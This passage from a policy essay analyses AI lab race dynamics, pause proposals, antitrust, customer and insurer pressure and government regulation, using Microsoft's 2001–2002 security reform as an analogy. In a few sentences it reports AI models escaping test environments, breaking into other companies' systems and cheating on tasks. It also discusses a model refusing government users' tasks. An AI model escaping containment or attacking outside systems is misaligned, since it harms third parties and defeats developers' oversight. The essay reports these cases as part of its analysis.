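It also weakens if the two companies face the same choice repeatedly. Each can then offer to halt as long as the other does, and to race permanently once the other breaks the deal. A company that cheats gains $4 billion once and gives up $1 billion in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if the company values each round at 80% or more of the one before it, as it easily would if rounds were two months apart. But this only works if each company can see what the other is doing and no single round decides the whole contest. Many people at the labs doubt the second condition, because they expect that whichever company automates AI research first will pull away from the rest.

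Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model on that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The more care the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

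Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding competitors generally makes disaster more likely. For example, when teams know one another's skill and regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. If skill is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1), so it falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. But when each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than care, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then likely to be skilled enough to take more care and still finish first.

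Their other main result, which is less intuitive, is that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic know from public tests that they are level, so in this model neither has any room to be careful. However, the model has one finishing line and one winner, while real developers sell competing products side by side for years. It describes a race to automate AI research better than it describes the present market.

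### The calls of June and July 2026

Anthropic called for a way out of this dilemma on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. They warned that AI systems might become able to design their successors without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

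Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause would require several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Favaro and Clark pointed to arms control treaties as proof that verification is possible, but noted that those treaties took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They wrote that if such a system existed, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause when the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

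They gave little weight to stopping alone. One lab could do it immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which company was in the lead. That fairly describes the payoff table, except that it omits the share of the risk a company removes by stopping, which is large in a market with two leaders.

Some press reports, including one in Fortune (2026), overstated the proposal by saying that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, when it had asked for the means to carry one out. Others questioned Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) cited an old accusation of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. The suspicion is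 reasonable, since an offer to stop if everyone else does doesn't bind a company until everyone else accepts. A joint pause would also preserve Anthropic's position at or near the top of the field. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would sincerely make the same offer, so the offer alone doesn't show what Anthropic wanted.

Employees of rival labs jointly made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July with 1,134 initial signatures. A copy of the list saved that day shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Five days later, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

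Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn profiles, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. SpaceX was notably absent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios reported.

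The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause, name a danger level that should trigger one or promise that their employers would do anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

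This restraint brought in people who disagreed about nearly everything else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, complained that the wording understated the danger. The statement is weak evidence that developers would accept a joint halt, because signing it did not require the companies to give anything up. It is better evidence that senior staff at competing labs see the same dilemma and do not expect to solve it without a government.

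In the same week, Microsoft organised a second letter, which appealed to US policymakers in defence of open-weight models. As Willison recounts, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. OpenAI supported both letters. They are compatible in principle, but open-weight models make a pause harder to enforce because anyone with enough chips can train them further. A government would have to watch many more companies than the few at the frontier.

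### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

When Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he said that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. In the United States the main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to release no new models for six months, they would risk the same treatment.

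Good intentions would not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agreed with each other to stop. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition is harmful. An agreement to slow a technology can also count as a restraint on competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

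The law allows other kinds of cooperation. Developers may share safety research and help write common technical standards, as long as each still decides for itself what to build and when to sell it. They may lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government. *Pacing the Frontier* falls under that protection. A pause that Congress ordered would not be a private agreement. Congress could also exempt a voluntary pause from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already offers some antitrust protection for voluntary agreements that the president sponsors for national defence.

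A public promise to stop if others stop, like Anthropic's in June, is harder to classify. A regulator could treat it as an invitation to collude, though that would be a strange case to bring against a company that was asking for government supervision. Antitrust law blocks the quickest form of joint halt, a private deal among a few chief executives, but does little to prevent the form the labs have requested. Verification is the harder problem, since an antitrust exemption would not help Anthropic find out whether a competitor was secretly training a model.

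### What developers have given up on their own

Developers sometimes forgo sales without waiting for their rivals. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to find and repair such flaws, instead of selling it to everyone. Favaro and Clark report that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the programme's first weeks.

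This decision sacrificed real revenue, because Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model. In the condition above, the company accepted some D and L to avoid a harm that would have fallen mostly on strangers. The harm was also unusually easy to foresee and trace. If criminals had used a newly released Claude model to break into hospitals or banks, most people would have known where the tool came from, so Anthropic would have borne more of the damage than it would in most accidents.

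The restriction hurt Anthropic less than a halt would have. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. It may have lacked the computing power to offer its largest model to everyone anyway. It also kept using Mythos Preview itself, and its research continued at full speed. In March, before the announcement, 130 of its research staff answered a survey about working with the model, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI. Microsoft, by contrast, stopped development work in 2002 while it kept selling the product.

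Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next pre-training run by at least six weeks is closer to Microsoft's halt, as are OpenAI's training pauses after its models broke into other companies' systems. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, but a month later it announced a delay that no rival had promised to match. Anthropic's ownership and legal form may have made the delay easier. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the company is legally required to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' profits, so impatient investors would find it hard to force the founders to move faster.

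These cases suggest that L stays small for a delay of a few weeks. Six weeks is shorter than the usual gap between one OpenAI model and the next, and a customer may not notice a delay of that length. A six-month halt would span about three of a rival's releases, and no leading developer has yet tried a halt that long alone.

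## How business customers and insurers press software and AI vendors

A business that thinks a product is unsafe can stop buying it or complain, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Most of Microsoft's customers complained, because switching to another product was too expensive. AI customers can switch more cheaply, but they can rarely tell which model is safer, and much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it.

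### Why buyers rarely pay for safety they cannot see

Both levers depend on what the buyer knows. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show what happens when sellers know more than buyers, and Anderson applied the idea to security in 2001. In Anderson and Moore's version, a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will pay no more than the average, $1,500. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell, even though buyers would pay $2,000 for a car they knew was good. Only lemons remain, and the price falls towards $1,000.

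Software buyers have difficulty judging how secure a product is. A vendor that spends heavily on security can't charge much extra for it, because a careless competitor can make the same claims without spending anything. Customers who switch vendors may only exchange known flaws for undiscovered ones, and if they complain instead, they may get a promise that is impossible to check.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers, an argument that goes back to *The Market for Silver Bullets*. Anderson and Moore partly agree, writing that vendors often don't know how secure their own software is. The remedy depends on whether vendors know about the flaws. If they do, a law could make them disclose what they know, but if nobody knows, somebody has to run tests. The objection applies better to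 AI than to used cars, because developers discover some of a model's behaviour only after they release it.

### Why few customers left Microsoft in 2001

The worms of 2001 gave buyers some of the information they had lacked. After Nimda, the research firm Gartner urged companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to "immediately investigate alternatives" to Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server. Gartner seldom warned clients off a particular product, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, and The Register (2001) remarked on the warning's bluntness. Gartner's John Pescatore, who wrote it, acknowledged that competing servers had security breaches too, but said IIS needed a patch almost every week. He expected the attacks to continue until Microsoft released a completely rewritten IIS, which he did not expect before the end of 2002, according to Bekker's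 *Gartner* (2001). A Microsoft spokesman called the recommendation extreme and said Nimda had not hurt customers who kept their patches up to date.

Few customers followed Gartner's advice. The monitoring firm Netcraft found that about 150,000 IIS sites, at 80,000 internet addresses, disappeared from the web in September. *Netcraft on IIS* (Bekker, 2001) reports that only about 2,000 of those addresses were then running a competing server. In October, 131,417 sites switched, mostly to Apache, but they made up only 1.4% of the 9.6 million sites on IIS.

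New sites more than made up for these losses. Netcraft (2001) counted 10.8 million IIS sites in its next survey. Microsoft's share of active sites, which exclude unused web addresses, fell from 28.5% to 26.4%, but Netcraft attributed this mainly to Homestead, a host of free home pages that had cut off many of its users to make them pay. By the end of the year, IIS had 30.75% of the market, according to the trade magazine Baseline (2002).

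Pescatore told Baseline that switching would have cost too much for 90% of organisations. Apache was free, but rewriting one complex application to run on another server could cost $200,000. Kevin Baradet, who ran the network at Cornell University's business school, said "You can't switch" because the school's software for course registration and alumni records was designed for IIS. A Canadian systems integrator disagreed, having moved its own website with a $1,500 server and two or three days' work. Both were probably right about their own systems, since a plain website is much easier to move than an application.

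Customers instead secured their existing servers. Netcraft reported a large fall in the number of vulnerable IIS shopping sites, which it attributed to the disruption from Code Red and a Microsoft patch that fixed several old flaws at once.

In May 2001 J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, a Michigan firm with eight employees, began charging clients 5% to 15% more for insurance against hacking if they ran their internet operations on Windows NT. eWeek's *Insurer Considers Microsoft NT High-Risk* (2001) reports that Wurzler had found in 400 security assessments that NT administrators changed jobs often and left patches uninstalled. By September the surcharge also applied to IIS, according to eWeek's *Insurance Rates Rising*. Clients could earn a discount by proving that they had installed every patch, so their premiums depended on how they maintained their systems as well as on which software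 they used.

The surcharge was too small to change customers' behavior. A policy cost about $4,000 a year for each $1 million of cover, so the full 15% added only $600, far less than the cost of rewriting an application. The insurer AIG and the broker Aon declined to add a similar surcharge. After Nimda, eWeek still found no other insurer or broker that planned to treat IIS differently. Chubb, a large insurer, said it would cover a company infected by both worms if the company could show good security.

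### What reached Gates

Microsoft responded quickly to its customers' anger. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that within about two weeks of Gartner's advice, Windows executives had reviewed their security tools, held conference calls with important customers around the world and announced a new security programme.

Gates expressed the same concern in his memo, the full text of which Microsoft has published. He wrote that the company would succeed only if chief information officers and consumers saw that it had built a trustworthy platform. He also worried that a flaw in one product would damage "our customers' view of us as a company". He did not mention Gartner, insurers or lost customers.

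Other testimony is mixed. Mike Nash, who ran Microsoft's security business unit, said customer feedback had helped persuade the company to undertake its security work (Singer, 2003, *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*). But Nash was speaking a year after the memo and described the feedback as coming from that year. In the interview with Stevenson, Lipner pointed to the worms and did not say that customers had threatened to leave.

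Pescatore's explanation fits most of this evidence. He said in Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft* that before 2001 Gates had believed consumers wanted ease of use more than security. If Pescatore is right, the complaints mattered because they changed Gates's view of what would sell. Microsoft had lost few customers, but it saw that it might struggle to win new ones for .NET.

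Many customers welcomed the memo. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes Andrew Baker of the test-preparation company Princeton Review as saying, "It's about time." An administrator on a Windows project at Bank of America was less impressed, because Microsoft had promised better security with every recent version of Windows. An IDC analyst was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing complaints that users had made loudly for years.

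The lemons problem continued after Microsoft's products improved. In 2008 Khalid Kark, an analyst at Forrester, told Computerworld that Microsoft had probably found it harder than expected to convince buyers that its software was now more secure.

### What companies ask of AI vendors

Before a large company buys access to an AI model, its security staff usually send the vendor a questionnaire. They ask where the vendor stores data, who can read it, whether the vendor trains models on it and how soon it will tell customers about a breach. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. But these questionnaires mostly cover the buyer's own data, so a vendor could answer every question well and still sell a model that cheats on its tasks or helps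 an attacker.

Buyers may also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, assesses the risks to the people affected, makes named staff responsible and corrects the problems it finds. Anthropic was certified in January 2025. Certification saves buyers from asking many separate questions, and a developer that wants the sale has to set up a management process. However, the standard does not limit how often a model may misbehave, so two certified developers can sell models that differ greatly in safety.

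The company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the auditor. Anderson criticised this arrangement in government-backed schemes for evaluating security products, because it encourages vendors to seek the most lenient examiner. Certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. Anderson and Moore cite Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of the sites certified by one large provider. ISO/IEC 42001 may turn out better, but a buyer should treat it as evidence about the company's procedures, not its models.

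Contracts give buyers limited protection. The main AI developers offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. For most other losses, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 capped the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of the model can recover at most 2% of its loss. Large customers can negotiate better terms. For everyone else, the cap limits how much the developer has to pay, which gives it less reason to stop and fix a problem.

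Independent test results could do more than certificates, because they would let buyers compare models directly. Public comparisons of how often models misbehave have begun to appear, but a bank or hospital would still need tests that resemble its own work.

Surveys suggest that buyers care about safety. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, 46% of companies that switched models gave security and safety as a reason, compared with 44% for price and 42% for performance. Because the question combined security with safety, it's unclear how many companies were worried about their own data and how many about harm to others. Menlo also has a stake in Anthropic, which advertises its models as safe.

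Companies also seldom switch suppliers. Menlo found in 2025 that 11% had changed their model supplier over the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. For many buyers, the easiest way to get a better model is to wait for their current supplier's next release.

### Insurers and the risk from AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers might have to pay for AI losses they had never priced. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to the early 2000s, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking. Insurers then excluded cyberattacks from those policies and sold separate cover for them.

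Insurers have begun seeking to exclude AI risks from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to do so in some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

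It is not yet clear how many insurers use these exclusions. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers and so gains from their concern, says most businesses have not bought separate AI cover (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

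Insurers have paid few AI claims so far, but they worry that many could arrive at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that approves an entire production run, so one defect leads to thousands of identical claims.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than 20 claims in a year are very unlikely, and the insurer can set a price and keep a modest reserve. If the customers all use the same AI model and lose money only when it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer. Anderson and Moore gave a similar reason in 2006 for doubting that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it responsible for flaws in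 its software.

Exclusions do not put the same pressure on vendors as Wurzler's surcharge did. Wurzler charged customers more for using one product than another, which gave them a reason, however small, to choose the safer one. The new standard exclusions apply to all generative AI alike, so a business cannot lower its premium by choosing a safer model.

Insurers can also increase the pressure by excluding AI from general liability insurance, which covers harm to outsiders. A business that loses this cover must pay for such harm itself if a court holds it responsible. If it knows it has lost the cover, it has a stronger reason to ask its vendor for better contract terms or to keep AI away from dangerous work. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that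 a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Some insurers have started to price AI risk separately. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first, so such a policy could eventually reward a safer product. The cover would help most with failures that a buyer can measure, such as a fall in accuracy.

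### Lock-in and harm to outsiders

A buyer gains by leaving for a safer product when

b × r > s

Here r is the yearly harm that the buyer believes switching would prevent, b is the share of that harm the buyer would have suffered, and s is the cost of switching, including any loss of capability. The figures below are invented, except for the $200,000, which comes from Pescatore's estimate for a complex application.

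| Buyer | Harm prevented (r) | Buyer's share (b) | Gain to buyer | Cost of switching (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIS customer, 2001 | $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 | $200,000 | Stays and complains |
| AI customer, harm in its own systems | $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 | $20,000 | Leaves |
| AI customer, harm mostly to outsiders | $100,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 | Stays |
| AI customer that cannot tell which model is safer | $0 | any | $0 | $20,000 | Stays |

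Lock-in kept customers from leaving Microsoft, but it also gave them good reason to complain. The IIS customer in the table stays but would save $90,000 a year if Microsoft fixed the product.

AI customers can more credibly threaten to leave, and a developer's largest customers are few enough to make themselves heard. If an agent deletes or leaks a customer's data, the developer can expect complaints and lost sales. Customers should therefore be able to push developers to make models that are reliable and that protect customers' own systems.

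Business customers have much less reason to press vendors to protect other people than to protect the customers themselves. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that computer users might pay $100 to protect their own machines but would hardly spend $1 to stop those machines attacking Amazon or Microsoft. The worms of 2001 made infected computers attack others, but they also disrupted the owners' work, so Microsoft heard about them from paying customers.

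In the AI incidents of summer 2026, by contrast, customers lost nothing if the escaped agents had not touched their own systems, and Anthropic's sales kept growing. The companies the agents attacked could sue or turn to a government, but they could withhold purchases only if they were also customers.

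## How governments press vendors as buyers, regulators and plaintiffs

Like any customer, a government can refuse to buy a product, but it can also ban the product, regulate how it is made or sue its maker. In 2002 Microsoft felt this pressure mainly from government buyers, because little law applied to software. AI developers in 2026 deal with governments in all these roles, and the pressure does not always favour safety. The US military cut off Anthropic for keeping limits on its model, and a few months later export controls took two of Anthropic's newest models off the market.

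### The Air Force's complaints to Microsoft

In October 2001, three months before Gates's memo, John Gilligan, then deputy chief information officer of the US Air Force, said that racing to find and patch flaws before hackers exploited them was unsustainable. He urged government agencies to demand more secure software and to pay more for it if necessary, according to Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001).

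Gilligan became the Air Force's chief information officer in November 2001, with control of $6 billion a year in technology spending. He met senior Microsoft executives and told them the Air Force expected more secure software. In March 2002 he said publicly that the Air Force would give its business to suppliers with better security, as Acohido reported in *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (2002). Microsoft was the Air Force's largest supplier, and Gilligan hoped it would set an example for the others. Steve Lipner of Microsoft answered, "Message received." Acohido describes the Gates memo as a reaction to criticism from the Air Force and others, but gives no date for Gilligan's meetings, so some may have taken place after the memo.

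That March, Gilligan also told a House subcommittee that poor commercial software was the Air Force's biggest single vulnerability. According to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Hearings on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (2002), the Air Force counted more than a billion suspicious connection attempts in 2001, of which roughly a dozen succeeded. But Gilligan complained that staying safe required an endless series of costly and risky repairs.

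At the same hearing, Linton Wells, a senior Pentagon official, announced that from that summer the military's secure systems could use only commercial products that had passed a government-backed evaluation. Microsoft obtained this kind of certification for Windows 2000 in October 2002, but the Blaster worm infected Windows 2000 machines the following August. The evaluators had mostly checked whether the product's security features matched a written specification, rather than looking for flaws in its code.

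Government Executive's *Air Force CIO urges software firms to excise vulnerabilities* (2003) reports that Gilligan was still complaining in March 2003 that someone found at least one flaw a day that could shut the Air Force down. By then the Air Force was spending more on patching software than on buying it. That summer it opened talks with Steve Ballmer about merging its contracts, and Gilligan made security the priority. The resulting deal, worth roughly $500 million, replaced 38 software contracts and nine support contracts with two agreements, according to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m*.

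Under the deal, Microsoft and the Air Force developed a few standard configurations of Windows with strict security settings. Windows had thousands of security settings, which vendors usually left switched off when they shipped their products. The standard configurations locked more than 600 of them, according to Zetter's *Microsoft Offers Secure Windows … But Only to the Government* (2009). Computers without the locked settings could not join the network. Lopez explains in *New agreement will strengthen network security*, the Air Force's own account, that bases had previously run thousands of different configurations and that technicians in most places installed each patch one computer at a time. Standard settings cut the time to install a patch from 57 days to less than 72 hours, according to Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007). They also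 became the model for a standard across the federal government.

The contract was small for Microsoft. If the $500 million covered the same six years over which the Air Force counted its savings, it came to about $83 million a year, or 0.3% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2002. Even so, Ballmer took a personal interest. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who had long wanted governments to use their purchasing power this way, quotes a report that Microsoft agreed surprisingly quickly (Schneier, in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*). Agreeing required little of Microsoft, since the deal changed how it configured and patched Windows but not the code. The deal came too late to have caused the stand-down, but it shows that a determined customer can extend a reform already under way.

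### How little the law required of software makers

Software licences in 2002 usually disclaimed responsibility for flaws, and American courts usually upheld those disclaimers. Gilligan later called the period an era of "buyer beware". In 2000, for example, a builder that had bid $1.95 million too low because of a software bug was held to a licence clause that limited its compensation to the price of the software. The ruling came from the Supreme Court of Washington, Microsoft's home state.

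Regulators could act when a company broke its promises. In August 2002 Microsoft settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had accused it of overstating the security of Passport, its website sign-in service. Microsoft paid no fine but agreed to run a security programme for Passport and have an outside auditor check it every two years. The order was to last 20 years, far longer than any commitment in Gates's memo. But it covered only Passport, and the FTC had a case only because Microsoft had advertised it as secure. No general US law required a company to make its software secure.

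### A military customer that wanted fewer restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reversed the roles of 2002. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

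The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare the company a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

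The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage because, at $100 million a year, it was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of 2025. The ban on contractors was the greater threat because it used the government's power over other companies to take away Anthropic's commercial customers, whereas Gilligan could threaten Microsoft only with his own budget.

Two courts then reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court struck down the broad measures as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Anthropic could not access the copies the military was running. The judge added that the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers.

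On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower exclusion, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The two sides had also disagreed over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than to punish it for its opinions. One of the three judges dissented.

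On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a reasonable concern, since soldiers could die if a model refused an order during an operation. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the judges in the majority called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, a description that fits competitors' models equally well. The technology trade group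 CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what counts as a supply chain risk. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised objections like its own. A developer that watched the dispute would learn that it can lose a government contract over safety limits, but also that Anthropic kept its limits and its sales grew several times over during the year.

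### What federal buyers ask for

Civilian agencies buy AI under different rules, set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memos require agencies to test an AI system before using it for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions about a person's benefits or safety, and to monitor it afterwards. Contracts must bar vendors from training public models on an agency's private data without consent, and should make it easy to change suppliers. The rules exempt national security systems.

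Another memo, from December 2025, requires vendors of language models to commit to truthful and ideologically neutral answers. It carries out an order President Trump signed that July against what he called "woke AI".

The government also checks how vendors protect data. Before the dispute, Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work, and Claude had received the highest cloud security authorisation for unclassified information. Like the questionnaires that private companies send to AI vendors, these checks barely test whether the developer can keep a model under control during training. The Air Force's contract suggests that a federal buyer could ask for more, for example by purchasing only models that had passed independent tests for cheating or sabotage. But the government would first have to want good tests and have access to them.

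### Models that the government held back

In summer 2026 the Trump administration began controlling which new models reached the market. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. Nolan reported at the end of July that the administration had been restricting and selectively releasing models for two months with few rules and little transparency.

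Export controls limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, including some who live in the United States. They are easier to apply to a machine tool than to an online service with users around the world. To be sure of complying, a developer that cannot check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone.

These restrictions kept a finished product from the whole market, which no customer of Microsoft's could do in 2001. They also affected the two leading competitors within weeks of each other, so neither could take full advantage of the other's delay. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly over the summer, which suggests that a suspension of a few weeks does little lasting damage.

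The episode is a weak model for a lasting process. Microsoft's engineers knew in advance from the SDL what their product had to pass before release. A developer cannot design its training to meet unpublished criteria. Release controls also do not cover a model that is still inside the company. One of the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

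### What California and the European Union require

California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes a way to meet those duties, which apply whether or not a developer signs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

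| | California's Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the safety rules | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Before release | Publish a report on the model, including risk assessments | Assess the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the AI Office |
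| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | The European Commission can demand it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's Act defines a "large" developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. It lets each company decide which risks are acceptable, then penalises the company for failing to follow its own framework or for making false statements about it. This resembles the FTC's case against Microsoft over Passport, which Microsoft could have avoided by promising nothing. The Act improves on that by requiring large developers to make a promise.

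California's definition of a critical incident covers loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured. A model that escaped and stole data without hurting anyone might not be covered, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that pointed to a catastrophic risk.

The European code comes closer to the SDL. Signatories must consider four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company chooses its own limits for these risks, but it must set them in advance and may not proceed if the model exceeds them. The Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August 2026, so it is still uncertain how willing it is to use that power.

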